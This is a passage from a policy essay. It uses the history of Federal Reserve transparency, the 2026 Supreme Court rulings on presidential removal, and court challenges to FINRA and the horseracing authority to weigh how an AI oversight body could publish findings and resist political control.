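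The public can read those remarks because of Henry Gonzalez, another Texas populist, who had called for Volcker's impeachment and later chaired the House Banking Committee. In 1993 he pressed the Federal Reserve to keep and publish full records of its meetings. Under his committee's questioning, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan acknowledged that the staff had typed transcripts going back to 1976. Some committee members said they had not known the transcripts existed.

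Gonzalez wanted publication within weeks, but the Federal Reserve settled on a five-year delay for transcripts. It also began to publish minutes, which now appear about three weeks after each meeting. From February 1994 it issued a statement when it changed rates. The first statement announced a rate rise that surprised investors, and the Dow Jones index fell 2.4 per cent that day. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, attributes the minutes and transcripts to pressure from Congress, though Greenspan often gets the credit.

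In 1996, according to transcripts that later caused embarrassment, Greenspan warned colleagues that if their 2 per cent inflation target "gets out of this room," it would cause them more trouble than they expected. He also said that unelected officials had no right to make such a fundamental choice for a democracy. It was odd to say this while keeping the choice secret from voters, who could not judge it until years later.

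### The audit campaign after 2008

In the financial crisis of 2008 the Federal Reserve lent more than $1 trillion, much of it under a rarely used emergency power, and refused to name the borrowers. The loans kept credit flowing, but some went to companies that people blamed for the crisis. At a hearing in 2011, Walter Jones, a North Carolina Republican, asked why the Fed could help giant companies when businesses in his district could not get loans from their own banks.

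Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican congressman from Texas, wanted the Government Accountability Office to audit everything the Federal Reserve did, including its interest-rate decisions, and thought the country would be better off with no central bank. Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator from Vermont, wanted to know who had received the Federal Reserve's money. Their alliance was powerful because the two men did not have to agree on what the Federal Reserve should do.

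In May 2010 the Senate voted on two proposals to audit the Federal Reserve. Sanders had cut his proposal back to a one-time audit and the release of the borrowers' names, and it passed 96 to 0. David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, then proposed ending the audit exemption for monetary policy, and lost 37 to 62. Republicans backed Vitter by 30 to 10, but only seven Democrats joined them. Binder and Spindel think the first vote weakened support for Vitter's proposal, because senators who had just voted for openness could more easily vote against a full audit.

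The limited version became part of the Dodd-Frank Act that July. The Act bars the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single company. Its emergency loans must go through programmes that are open to many borrowers, approved by the Treasury secretary and closed to insolvent companies. It must explain each use of the power to Congress within seven days, though it can ask that only the senior members of two committees see the details. It names emergency borrowers a year after a programme ends, and ordinary borrowers about two years after they borrow. Congress also gave the Federal Reserve new power to supervise the largest financial companies, even though many members thought it had failed to supervise banks properly before the crisis.

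The Federal Reserve released the names of borrowers in December 2010, including Ford, Toyota, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. Bloomberg and Fox News had sued for records of its routine lending to banks, and a court ruling forced it to release them in March 2011. The Government Accountability Office finished the one-time audit that July. It recommended better internal controls and more disclosure, but the Congressional Research Service judged that the audit revealed very little the Federal Reserve had not already published.

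Newspapers noticed a GAO table that seemed to show $16 trillion in Federal Reserve loans. The Federal Reserve never had more than $1.6 trillion outstanding, even on the broadest measure. GAO had added up every loan regardless of its length. If a bank borrows $1 billion overnight and renews the loan every day for a year, that counts as $365 billion, while a one-year loan of the same size counts as $1 billion.

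The campaign for a full audit continued. The House passed Paul's bill 327 to 98 in 2012 and a successor 333 to 92 in 2014, when 106 Democrats and all but one Republican voted for it. Democrats from closely fought districts were nearly thirty percentage points more likely to vote yes than those in safe seats. They took little risk, because the bill had almost no chance of passing the Senate. On January 12, 2016, a majority of senators voted, 53 to 44, to take up a version from Paul's son Rand, a Kentucky senator, but Senate rules required 60 votes to proceed to debate. A House committee approved the bill again in 2017, with a favourable report (House of Representatives' *House Report 115-318*), but it never became law.

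### Blame, power and the duty to explain

Binder and Spindel see a cycle in which Congress blames the Federal Reserve for an economic crisis and then reopens the Federal Reserve Act. Congress often gives the institution more power, because somebody has to manage the next crisis, and demands more explanation in return. They call the Federal Reserve's independence a myth because it depends on Congress for its powers, while Congress keeps it as a convenient target for blame.

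Their main evidence is a count of 879 bills about the Federal Reserve's powers and structure, introduced by 333 members of Congress between 1947 and 2014. Members introduced more bills when unemployment rose, and the bills leaned towards restricting the Federal Reserve when the economy was doing badly. In a later analysis of quarterly figures from 1973 to 2014, the number of bills also rose in the quarter after interest rates went up. The coefficient is 0.47, which would mean about 60 per cent more bills if this analysis used the same type of statistical model as their earlier work.

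A second kind of evidence is how long the Federal Reserve took to adopt a public inflation target. Ben Bernanke first proposed one to his colleagues in 2002. In January 2009, as chairman, he consulted Barney Frank, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House committee, and Frank objected that a target for inflation alone would suggest indifference to jobs. The Federal Reserve waited until 2012 to adopt a target, although no law required Frank's consent.

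The cycle fits 2008 to 2010 best, when the Federal Reserve came out of the crisis with more supervisory power, less freedom to lend and much more to disclose. It fits the 1970s less well. According to a Cato Institute review of their book, Congress responded to that decade's inflation by setting goals and requiring transparency rather than giving the Federal Reserve more power. Under Volcker there was a crisis and plenty of blame but no major reform. Gonzalez got his transcripts while the economy was growing, largely through his own persistence as a committee chairman. Truman's fight with the Federal Reserve ended in an accord that Congress did not write.

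Unemployment also explains Democrats' bills better than Republicans'. *'Voting' to Audit the Fed* (Broz and Clark 2018) offers a rival explanation, that Democrats prefer low interest rates, Republicans prefer high ones, and each party supports curbs on the Federal Reserve when monetary policy goes against its preference. This accounts well for Republican votes in 2014 and 2016, when unemployment was falling but rates were still close to zero, but it doesn't explain why so many Democrats in marginal seats joined them. Both motives probably mattered. The number of bills is a weak measure of the danger to the Federal Reserve, because introducing one takes a member almost no effort.

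During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve again gained power, which gave politicians more decisions to fight about. In 2020 Congress told it to support lending to companies, small businesses, and state and local governments. Republicans then forced an end to that lending, and they later blocked one of President Joe Biden's nominees to the Board over her views on climate change.

An AI oversight body could also gain power after a disaster it failed to prevent, but only if Congress had no better institution to do the work. The Federal Reserve has usually been the only institution with the staff and money to respond. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, however, Congress could assign testing to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency instead.

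### Trump and the Federal Reserve, 2025–2026

The latest attack came from the president, so Binder and Spindel's theory, which is mainly about Congress, explains less of it. Donald Trump wanted lower interest rates than Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, would give him. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had sent the Federal Reserve subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his June 2025 Senate testimony about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. Powell said the real reason was his refusal to set rates as the president wished.

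Trump had already tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Board's seven governors, on August 25, 2025. He cited an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board, which she denies. Courts kept her in office, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that she could stay while the case continued. *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Trump promised to act again immediately.

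In October, President Trump set up a committee to investigate Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026)). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook refused in November to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White House has set the hearing for December 14 (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)). Hearings are normally a way to hold officials to account, but the president who wants to dismiss Cook also picked this panel.

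Powell's term as chair ended in May, and Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, replaced him. So far Warsh has not cut rates on request. On July 1 he said that the Federal Reserve would stay independent and bring inflation down (ABC News, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026). By late October a rate rise in December looked almost certain, according to Ehsan's *The Fed Is Cutting Back on Rate Votes for the First Time* (2026). Truman had a similar experience after he moved William McChesney Martin from the Treasury to the chairmanship in 1951. Martin defended the Federal Reserve's independence for nearly two decades.

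But Warsh has made the Federal Reserve less open. He shortened the statement it issues after meetings and removed its guidance about future rates, reasonably arguing that investors had come to rely too much on that guidance. He would not commit to holding press conferences after meetings (Cortright, 2026, *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces To Make Changes to Federal Reserve*). The number of meetings that set interest rates will fall from eight this year to six in 2028. He can make this change without Congress because the law requires only four meetings a year and doesn't specify how many must decide on rates (Gerlach, 2026, *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*).

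Warsh cannot cancel the twice-yearly testimony or the release of borrowers' names, because Congress requires both by law. The statements, press conferences, minutes and transcripts are mostly the Federal Reserve's own practice, though it adopted several of them under pressure. The charter of an AI body should require the disclosures its designers most want to preserve.

### What an AI oversight body could publish

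Congress has so far focused more on disclosure by AI companies, as in the FRONTIER Act, than on disclosure by their overseers. An oversight body would also need to explain its own decisions, and it could copy several of the Federal Reserve's tools for doing so.

| Tool | Federal Reserve | AI oversight body | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | A statement after each meeting, minutes weeks later | For each model, the risks tested, how serious the results were, what the developer fixed and how the board voted | Test questions, ways around safeguards, details useful for weapons |
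| Delayed transcripts | After five years | After three to five years | Classified passages, flaws still open to attack |
| Scheduled testimony | Twice a year | Twice a year, with a closed session | Secret findings, which members hear in the closed session |
| Outside audits | GAO, except on monetary policy | GAO on fairness, security and contractors; outside scientists with security clearance on the tests | Trade secrets, in the public version |

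Suppose the body finds that a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It could publish the finding in general terms, along with how well novices did without the model, what the developer changed and whether a second test showed less risk. It should not publish the instructions the model gave or the prompts that produced them. It should also keep the test questions secret, because developers could train the next model on them, on purpose or by accident, which would make the test unreliable.

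The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. In the 1930s, when the Reconstruction Finance Corporation published the names of banks it had lent to, depositors often rushed to withdraw their money. Announcing that a model has an unfixed flaw could similarly attract the people best able to exploit it. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, and an AI body could do the same. This approach fails when the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, because nobody can repair every copy.

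Delayed disclosure works much better for trade secrets than for dangerous knowledge. A training method that gives a company an advantage in 2027 may be common knowledge by 2029, but instructions for making a pathogen could be just as dangerous in 2040. The charter should set different rules for each. Companies would be tempted to call everything a trade secret, so they should have to justify each claim, which should expire after perhaps two years unless the body renews it.

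Auditors can work with secret material. In 1993 GAO proposed safeguards for Congress to adopt if it ever widened audits of the Federal Reserve, including secure storage, a ban on releasing confidential documents and a delay before auditors saw the most sensitive ones. Congress put similar protections into Dodd-Frank. An AI body could use all three safeguards. Dodd-Frank also lets GAO examine whether officials favoured particular companies when lending, and GAO could check an AI body for similar favouritism. It would be fair to do so if, for example, the body tested OpenAI's models in ten days and a smaller rival's in thirty.

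The audit exemption for monetary policy is a poor model for AI testing. Economists broadly agree on why politicians should not second-guess interest rates, and everyone can eventually see whether inflation fell. The science of AI evaluation is much less settled, and a bad test may go unnoticed for years. A pending decision could stay exempt from audit, but once it is final, scientists who work for neither the body nor the companies should be able to repeat a sample of the body's tests and publish their findings.

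The Federal Reserve doesn't keep a public log of its contacts with the White House, which would have helped in 1972. An AI body should keep a public log of its contacts with both the White House and AI companies. CAISSI officials, whom the White House has asked to report to it informally, could start one immediately.

### Whether disclosure helps the attackers

Much of the material for these attacks came from disclosures. Critics got the $16 trillion figure from an official audit, and prosecutors threatened Powell over his testimony to Congress. An AI body's disclosures would also give its opponents plenty of material. If it reported that it had found a serious flaw in a model and approved the model after a fix, some opponents would cite the report as proof that it had let a dangerous product through. Others would cite the same report as scaremongering by an elite that wants to keep AI for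 itself.

Greater openness hasn't obviously made the Federal Reserve better liked either. In Gallup's polls, 74 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in Greenspan in 2001, when he held no regular press conferences. By 2023, after two decades of increasing disclosure, only 36 per cent said the same of Powell. The inflation of 2021 and 2022 probably explains most of that low figure. Confidence in a chairman is not the same as trust in the institution, but people seem to judge the Federal Reserve mainly by the state of the economy.

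Secrecy did not keep the borrowers' names hidden, since both Congress and a court forced the Federal Reserve to publish lending records. By resisting for two years, it made ordinary loans look like something to hide. Disclosure also gave senators a moderate way to respond to public anger. They might have voted for a full audit of monetary policy, but instead they voted 96 to 0 for a measure the Federal Reserve could accept. Eccles used disclosure even better in 1951, when he released a record of the meeting before Truman's version could become the accepted one.

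An AI body should therefore publish its own figures first, in a form that is hard to misread, such as the number of models with an unfixed serious flaw at the end of each month. If it published only a running total of flaws found, the press could report one weakness in twelve versions of a model as twelve flaws, much as adding up repeated overnight loans produced the $16 trillion figure for the Fed's lending.

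## What the law allows: presidential removal and private regulators

A duty to publish findings is little help if the president can fire officials before they publish something he dislikes. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies for any reason, but in a separate decision that day it kept a Federal Reserve governor in her job.

### Why the president can fire most agency heads

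The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. A 1914 law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

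Slaughter sued, and a precedent involving the same agency and the same clause supported her. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Court had ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt for firing William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who stood in the way of the New Deal. For ninety years, Congress relied on that case when it created agencies whose heads had for-cause protection, which meant a president needed a substantial reason to dismiss them. Courts at first applied the case broadly to agencies run by several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

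In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to overrule *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had let Congress limit the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, who needs officers to help carry out the laws but can answer only for those he is free to dismiss. The first Congress had taken the same view in 1789, when it debated who could remove department heads. The 1935 Court had justified an exception by calling the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected those labels, writing that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties.

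The FTC writes binding rules, judges companies in its own proceedings and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all of this as executive power. An AI regulator that set binding safety rules and punished developers would clearly be exercising executive power too. It could still exist, because in earlier cases of this kind the Court struck out the clause restricting removal and left the agency in place.

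Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers partly because it thought presidents could not control them, and now presidents can. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution under a third agency's rules. If Congress tried to take the powers back, the president would probably veto the bill, so Congress may need two thirds of both chambers to recover powers it gave away by a simple majority. Supporters of a new, independent AI regulator might likewise end up giving the next president control over which models reach the market.

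Roberts left some bodies outside the rule, including organizations that Congress charters but that have no government power, such as the Boy Scouts, and agencies that only investigate and report to Congress. He also set aside the Federal Reserve and specialized courts such as the Tax Court. He did not discuss lower-ranking officials, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that his reasoning could apply to them too. For now, precedents going back to 1886 still let Congress limit the removal of some officials appointed by department heads.

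Congress could therefore try giving for-cause protection to the chief tester at CAISSI, as the Commerce Department's AI unit is now called, while leaving the president free to dismiss the commerce secretary. The secretary could not easily fire the tester, but could still overrule or ignore the results.

### Why Federal Reserve governors are different

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. In Trump v. Cook, they joined the three dissenters from Slaughter to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. This time Trump had named a cause, alleging mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. The government argued that courts could not review his decision, that almost any concern about an official's conduct was sufficient cause, and that judges could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected all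 three arguments because accepting any one of them would have left Fed governors with almost no protection from removal.

Roberts did not fully define "cause", but he said judges should consider how serious the misconduct was, how closely it relates to the official's duties, and whether the president really wants a more agreeable replacement. He decided the case on a narrower point. Because the law gave Cook a fixed term and for-cause protection, Trump owed her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. She had received only a social media post that said she "must resign, now!!!" and linked to a news article. Roberts added that Trump could try again with a proper procedure, and the White House hearing set for December 14 looks like that second attempt.

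The strongest protection an American regulator has so far is mainly a right to a hearing. If the directors of an AI body had it, a hostile president could still search their old mortgages, tax returns and share dealings for a cause to fire them, and judges would have to decide whether he had found one. Even so, the protection is worth having. Cook is still in office more than fifteen months after Trump tried to fire her, while Slaughter has lost her seat.

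After Slaughter, it was not obvious why Federal Reserve governors could have this protection. The government had not challenged it, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent, and Roberts answered him in a few paragraphs. He wrote that the founders knew the danger of political control over money, so they kept the First Bank of the United States independent of the president, and Congress later did the same for the Second. The Federal Reserve is much more powerful than either bank, but Roberts thought it followed the same principle, and he saw no reason for the tradition to stay "trapped in amber." Kavanaugh also argued that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause economic turmoil, and he did not want to risk that while the Court considered the question.

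In a footnote, Roberts limited the exception largely to the Federal Reserve as it now stands. He wrote that he was not suggesting Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." This probably rules out putting AI oversight inside the Federal Reserve to gain its protection from presidential removal.

### The objections from history

Thomas argued that the two early Banks were short-lived corporations with no government power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or hold their reserves. The Federal Reserve's board, by contrast, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules and ban people from working in banking. The Fed's designers also did not think they were continuing an American tradition. Paul Warburg, the German-born banker who did much to shape the plan, wanted to copy Germany's central bank and compared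 the American system to Europe's in the time of the Medicis. Thomas would therefore let the president dismiss the governors at will.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not go that far. She objected that the Court had used a "conclusory analogy" to the early Banks to settle a huge question nobody had briefed. She also saw a serious tension with Slaughter, which she had joined, and asked how history could "support both a categorical rule and a carveout". She cited legal history by Aditya Bamzai and Aaron Nielson and by Lev Menand on the differences between the Federal Reserve and the Banks. Other historians disputed the categorical rule itself. In a brief that Sotomayor cited in Slaughter, the legal historian Noah Rosenblum and others argued that "quasi-judicial" was an established legal term long before 1935, not one the Court had made up to get around the Constitution.

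Thomas is right about the Banks' legal powers, but Roberts has the stronger argument about what they did in practice, since the Second Bank restrained state banks for years by demanding coin for their notes, although no law required it to. A weakness in the analogy that matters more for AI is that the Banks were independent because private stockholders elected most or all of their directors. Congress did not protect the Second Bank's five public directors from removal, and Roberts himself noted that the president could remove them. The Banks are therefore a fairly good precedent for a private board but a poor one for public officials with for-cause protection.

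### Could an AI body claim the same exception?

A lawyer for an AI body would do best to argue from the exception's purpose and say little about banking. A president might want to approve a powerful model early for much the same reason that presidents like low interest rates before an election. The economic gains would come during his term, while an attack using the model might happen under his successor.

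In both banking and AI oversight, even the suspicion of political pressure does damage. Hamilton feared that government control would hurt a bank's credit, and hospitals and foreign governments would similarly stop trusting a safety finding if they thought the White House had dictated it. The AI body could also be structured like the Federal Reserve, with its own income and some directors chosen by private parties. If a tradition that began with two commercial banks can cover a modern financial regulator, it is hard to see why it should be limited to financial institutions. Justice Sotomayor raised nearly the same question in Slaughter.

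This is a good policy argument, but it would probably lose in court. Roberts relied on a line of specific institutions going back to the founding, and technical safety has no such history. The closest example is a board Congress set up in 1792 to check that the new Mint's coins contained enough gold and silver. It helps the other side, because most of its members were cabinet officials whom the president could fire. Sotomayor cited the board as an early example of independence because the chief justice also sat on it. Roberts replied that the president could have removed even the chief justice from the board, though not from the Court.

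The votes look just as discouraging. Even if all three dissenters in Slaughter supported an exception for AI, they would need two more justices. The two most likely, Roberts and Kavanaugh, both tied Cook to the history of central banking. Barrett asked whether history might allow other exceptions, but she did so to complain that the majority had set no limit.

Congress could put a for-cause clause in an AI charter anyway. If the Court struck it out, the rest of the law would probably survive, so Congress would lose little by trying. But members might give the body sweeping powers because they trusted the clause, and the president would gain control of those powers if the Court struck the clause out.

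### A private board, and when it counts as government

A private board avoids the removal problem because its members never worked for the president. This is the main attraction of the FINRA model for Thomas, the former White House budget official who first proposed it for AI. But private status also gives opponents two lines of attack, and the brokerage Alpine Securities has used both against FINRA. As Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* summarizes them, either FINRA is private and has too much government power, or it is part of the government and its officers were not properly appointed.

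The usual test for deciding between the two comes from a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, which had refused to display an artist's political billboard. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation, the Court held that a corporation is part of the government if it meets these conditions:

- The government created it by a special law.
- It exists to pursue government objectives.
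- The government permanently keeps the power to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all of them, although the law that created it said it was not a government agency.

An AI body founded by Congress would easily meet the first two conditions, so its status would depend on who appointed its board. If the president appointed six of eleven directors, the body would be part of the government, and he could dismiss those six at will if it had binding powers. If he appointed only five, the body would probably stay private. The Second Bank, with five public directors out of 25, would have counted as private under this test.

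A body set up as a private corporation can still be part of the government. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a non-profit corporation to oversee auditors. The SEC appoints all its members, and both sides in Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010) accepted that it was part of the government. The SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause as well. Board members therefore had two layers of protection from the president. The Court held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. It struck down the limit on the SEC's power to remove members but allowed the board to keep operating.

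Slaughter has now removed the upper layer of protection too. Gorsuch pointed out in a footnote that Congress never wrote any protection for SEC commissioners into the law, though everyone had acted as if it had.

### What a private body may do to its members

A body that stays private can use government power only if a public agency has the final say, a rule known as private nondelegation. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal producers could only propose prices, and a federal commission could approve or change them. The Court upheld it in 1940. Judges still ask whether the private body is subordinate to a public one, which was the difference between the two coal laws. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a fund that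 subsidizes phone and internet service, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decisions.

Alpine's case tested how this applies to punishment. FINRA wanted to expel the firm quickly for allegedly breaking its rules. Membership is compulsory, so expulsion would have put Alpine out of business. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court objected that FINRA could otherwise shut a firm out "without governmental superintendence or control," as quoted in the National Law Review. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), all three judges agreed on requiring SEC review first but split 2 to 1 on FINRA's wider authority.

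Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, but in June 2025 the Court declined to hear the case. That left FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). In April 2026 a federal trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed most of the claims by Alpine and a second brokerage because the firms had not pleaded them adequately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Howell ruled that the remaining claim, about a right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. FINRA has won so far, but mostly on procedural grounds, so its wins would give a new AI body only limited reassurance.

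The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has fared worse in court. In 2020 Congress empowered this private corporation to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under FTC supervision. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down because the Authority's rulemaking was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC abrogate, add to or modify the Authority's rules, as Judge Duncan of that court later recounted. 600 Camp's *Off to the Races* (2024) reports that the same court then accepted the rulemaking and held that the Authority's directors were not government officers under the Amtrak test, but still rejected the Authority's power to enforce the rules.

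The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider its ruling in light of Consumers' Research. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued the ruling and said the newer case changed nothing. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* quotes the court's objection that the Authority can investigate, search, issue subpoenas, levy fines and go to court "all without the FTC's say-so." The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, partly because the FTC could use its power over the rules to limit enforcement.

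FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reported that the appeals courts were still split in July and predicted that the dispute would return to the Supreme Court. Anyone drafting an AI charter in December 2026 should plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter rule, because a developer with offices in Texas could sue there. Under that rule, it would not be enough for the supervisor to hear appeals after the private body had searched a company's records and fined it.

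### How the SEC tightened its grip, 1934–1975

The supervisor's control over a private regulator may also grow. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges keep writing and enforcing their own rules. The SEC could order changes on certain subjects, but only after asking the exchange to make them and holding a hearing. In 1938 Congress extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the association that later became the core of FINRA. The association's new rules took effect after thirty days unless the SEC objected. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

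The system lost support in the late 1960s. Trading grew so fast that brokerages could not keep up with the paperwork, and many of them failed. The New York Stock Exchange had not prevented this, and it was still defending its members' fixed commissions, which the SEC abolished in May 1975. A month later Congress gave the SEC the power it now has over FINRA to approve most new rules before they take effect and to rewrite existing ones.

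The Cato Institute is right that this history shows a private regulator moving gradually towards government control, although the change took 41 years and followed failures by the industry's regulators. The first serious accident with a model that an AI body had approved would probably bring demands for greater government control much sooner than that.

The powers over private regulators' rules that Congress gave the SEC in 1975 now help those regulators defend themselves in court. When the Fifth Circuit objected to the horseracing law, Congress gave the FTC almost the same power over rules that the SEC has over FINRA. A self-regulator with the freedom the exchanges had in 1934 would have trouble surviving a lawsuit today. But in 1975 Congress trusted the SEC to be non-partisan, and nearly everyone believed its commissioners were independent of the president. In 2026 the Supreme Court put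 the agency under the president's control.

### Why a private board protects its members more than its decisions

These cases leave the designers of an AI body with a problem that they can't solve by choosing a different supervisor:

1. To bind a company that does not want to cooperate, the body needs the force of law behind its rules and penalties.
2. If it is private, a public agency must then have the last word on its rules and, at least in the Fifth Circuit, on its enforcement too.
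3. That agency carries out a law against private parties, so the president can dismiss the people who run it.
4. The president can therefore have the body's decisions reversed without dismissing any of its directors.

Suppose the body's board votes to stop the release of a model that helped testers break into a power company's network. The developer appeals to the Commerce Department, which would be the supervisor under Thomas's plan. The president wants the model out before a rival Chinese one, so he tells the commerce secretary to allow the release. If the secretary refuses, the president can replace him that afternoon with someone who will, much as Jackson replaced Duane. The model then goes on sale without the president having removed any of the body's directors.

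The Bessent plan would use the SEC as supervisor instead. To control it, the president would need a majority of its five commissioners. Getting one might take him longer than replacing one secretary, but the law no longer prevents him from removing commissioners.

The private board would still be useful. The president would have to overrule it through an agency, which normally has to give written reasons that a court can reject as arbitrary. If the board had already published its findings, the public could see what he had overruled. Inside a government laboratory, pressure from the president might stop the finding from being written down. Directors who can't lose their jobs are also more likely to make an unwelcome finding.

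The charter can improve the odds a little by specifying what happens if the supervisor does nothing. It could copy the 1938 law and let new rules take effect after thirty days unless the supervisor objects. A president who wanted to stop a rule would then have to get the supervisor to reject it openly. The courts would probably accept this arrangement, provided the supervisor could also change the rule later.

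Doing the same for a decision to block a model would be much harder. Such a decision resembles Alpine's expulsion, which the D.C. Circuit would not let take effect until the SEC had reviewed it. If courts treated a blocked model the same way, the developer could release it while the supervisor reviewed the decision, and a president who opposed the block would only need the supervisor to be slow. If the developer published the model's weights during the review, upholding the block would be useless.

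Congress could avoid part of this by writing the delay into the law. Companies planning a large merger already have to notify the government and wait, usually for thirty days. A similar law could forbid the release of any frontier model until thirty days after the developer had submitted it for testing. Congress would then impose the delay, and the private body would only run the tests. But the Justice Department, which the president controls, would still have to act against a developer that ignored the waiting period.

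### What the body could do without a supervisor

The problem arises only when the body uses the force of law. Many useful jobs do not need it.

| Function | What a private body can do alone | When it needs a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the models that developers submit, and publish the results | When it can force a developer to hand over a model or records |
| Standards | Write standards that companies may follow | When the law makes companies follow them |
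| Certification | Award a certificate that buyers and insurers may ask for | When nobody may sell a model without one |
| Penalties | Collect payments that a developer agreed to in a contract | When it can fine a developer that never agreed |
| Blocking release | Hold a developer to a contract in which it promised to wait | When it can stop a developer that made no such promise |

Testing is the safest of these, both legally and politically. A president could not order a private laboratory to change a result, and the laboratory would not need anyone's permission to publish it. The weakness of testing is that a developer that expected a bad result could refuse to submit its model.

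Standards can also work without a supervisor, and an agency can later make them binding by adopting them. But the agency would have to adopt each new version separately, because a law ordering companies to obey whatever the private body wrote next would again let that body make law on its own. Since AI testing methods change every few months, the binding version would often be out of date.

A certificate could become powerful without legal backing. If hospitals refused to buy uncertified models and insurers refused to cover them, developers would have a strong commercial reason to take part. Demis Hassabis's proposal would start this way, but certification would later become compulsory, and a certificate that a company needs to do business works like a licence. The body would then need a supervisor, and the president would gain a way to overrule it. Its backers might reasonably keep certification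 voluntary for longer than Hassabis suggests, but they would have to accept that a reckless developer could stay out.

Contracts can reach a little further. Developers could sign an agreement to submit every frontier model, wait for the results and pay a penalty for releasing early. A court could enforce it like any other contract, whereas breaking the accord of September 2026 has no consequences. But no developer would have to sign, and competitors who agree to delay their products risk an antitrust suit. Thomas's stopgap would use the Defense Production Act to protect them from such suits, but only with the president's help.

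Congress could also run the tests itself. Slaughter leaves it free to create agencies that help it with its own work, such as the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss that office's head, the comptroller general. Congress can do so only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which requires a hearing and one of five listed causes. A testing laboratory on the same model would be well protected from the White House, but it could not order a developer to do anything, because the Court ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It would also depend on the executive branch for secret intelligence about threats.

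Only states can compel a developer without giving the president a say, because his removal power doesn't cover state officials. A large state could require any frontier model sold there to have a certificate from the private body, and the state could supervise that body. State constitutions have their own limits on private power, and developers would complain about having to satisfy several states at once. But the arrangement would survive a hostile president as long as Congress left it alone. The draft Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint would both prevent this arrangement by overriding state laws on frontier AI.

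## Control through money, staff and vacant seats

A body whose legal status is secure still needs money, staff and enough board members to hold a vote. Opponents who can't repeal its charter can target any of these, as Andrew Jackson did when he stopped depositing the government's money in the Second Bank. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut back two financial regulators that Congress had deliberately funded outside its yearly budget. Both still exist, though one opened only two enforcement investigations in a year.

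### Where regulators get their money

Most federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, depend on money that Congress must approve each year. Opponents can bargain an agency's money away without voting to abolish it, and an unrelated dispute can also interrupt funding, as in autumn 2025, when a budget fight closed much of the government for 43 days. Agencies can also lose money that Congress has already approved. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while a lawsuit continued.

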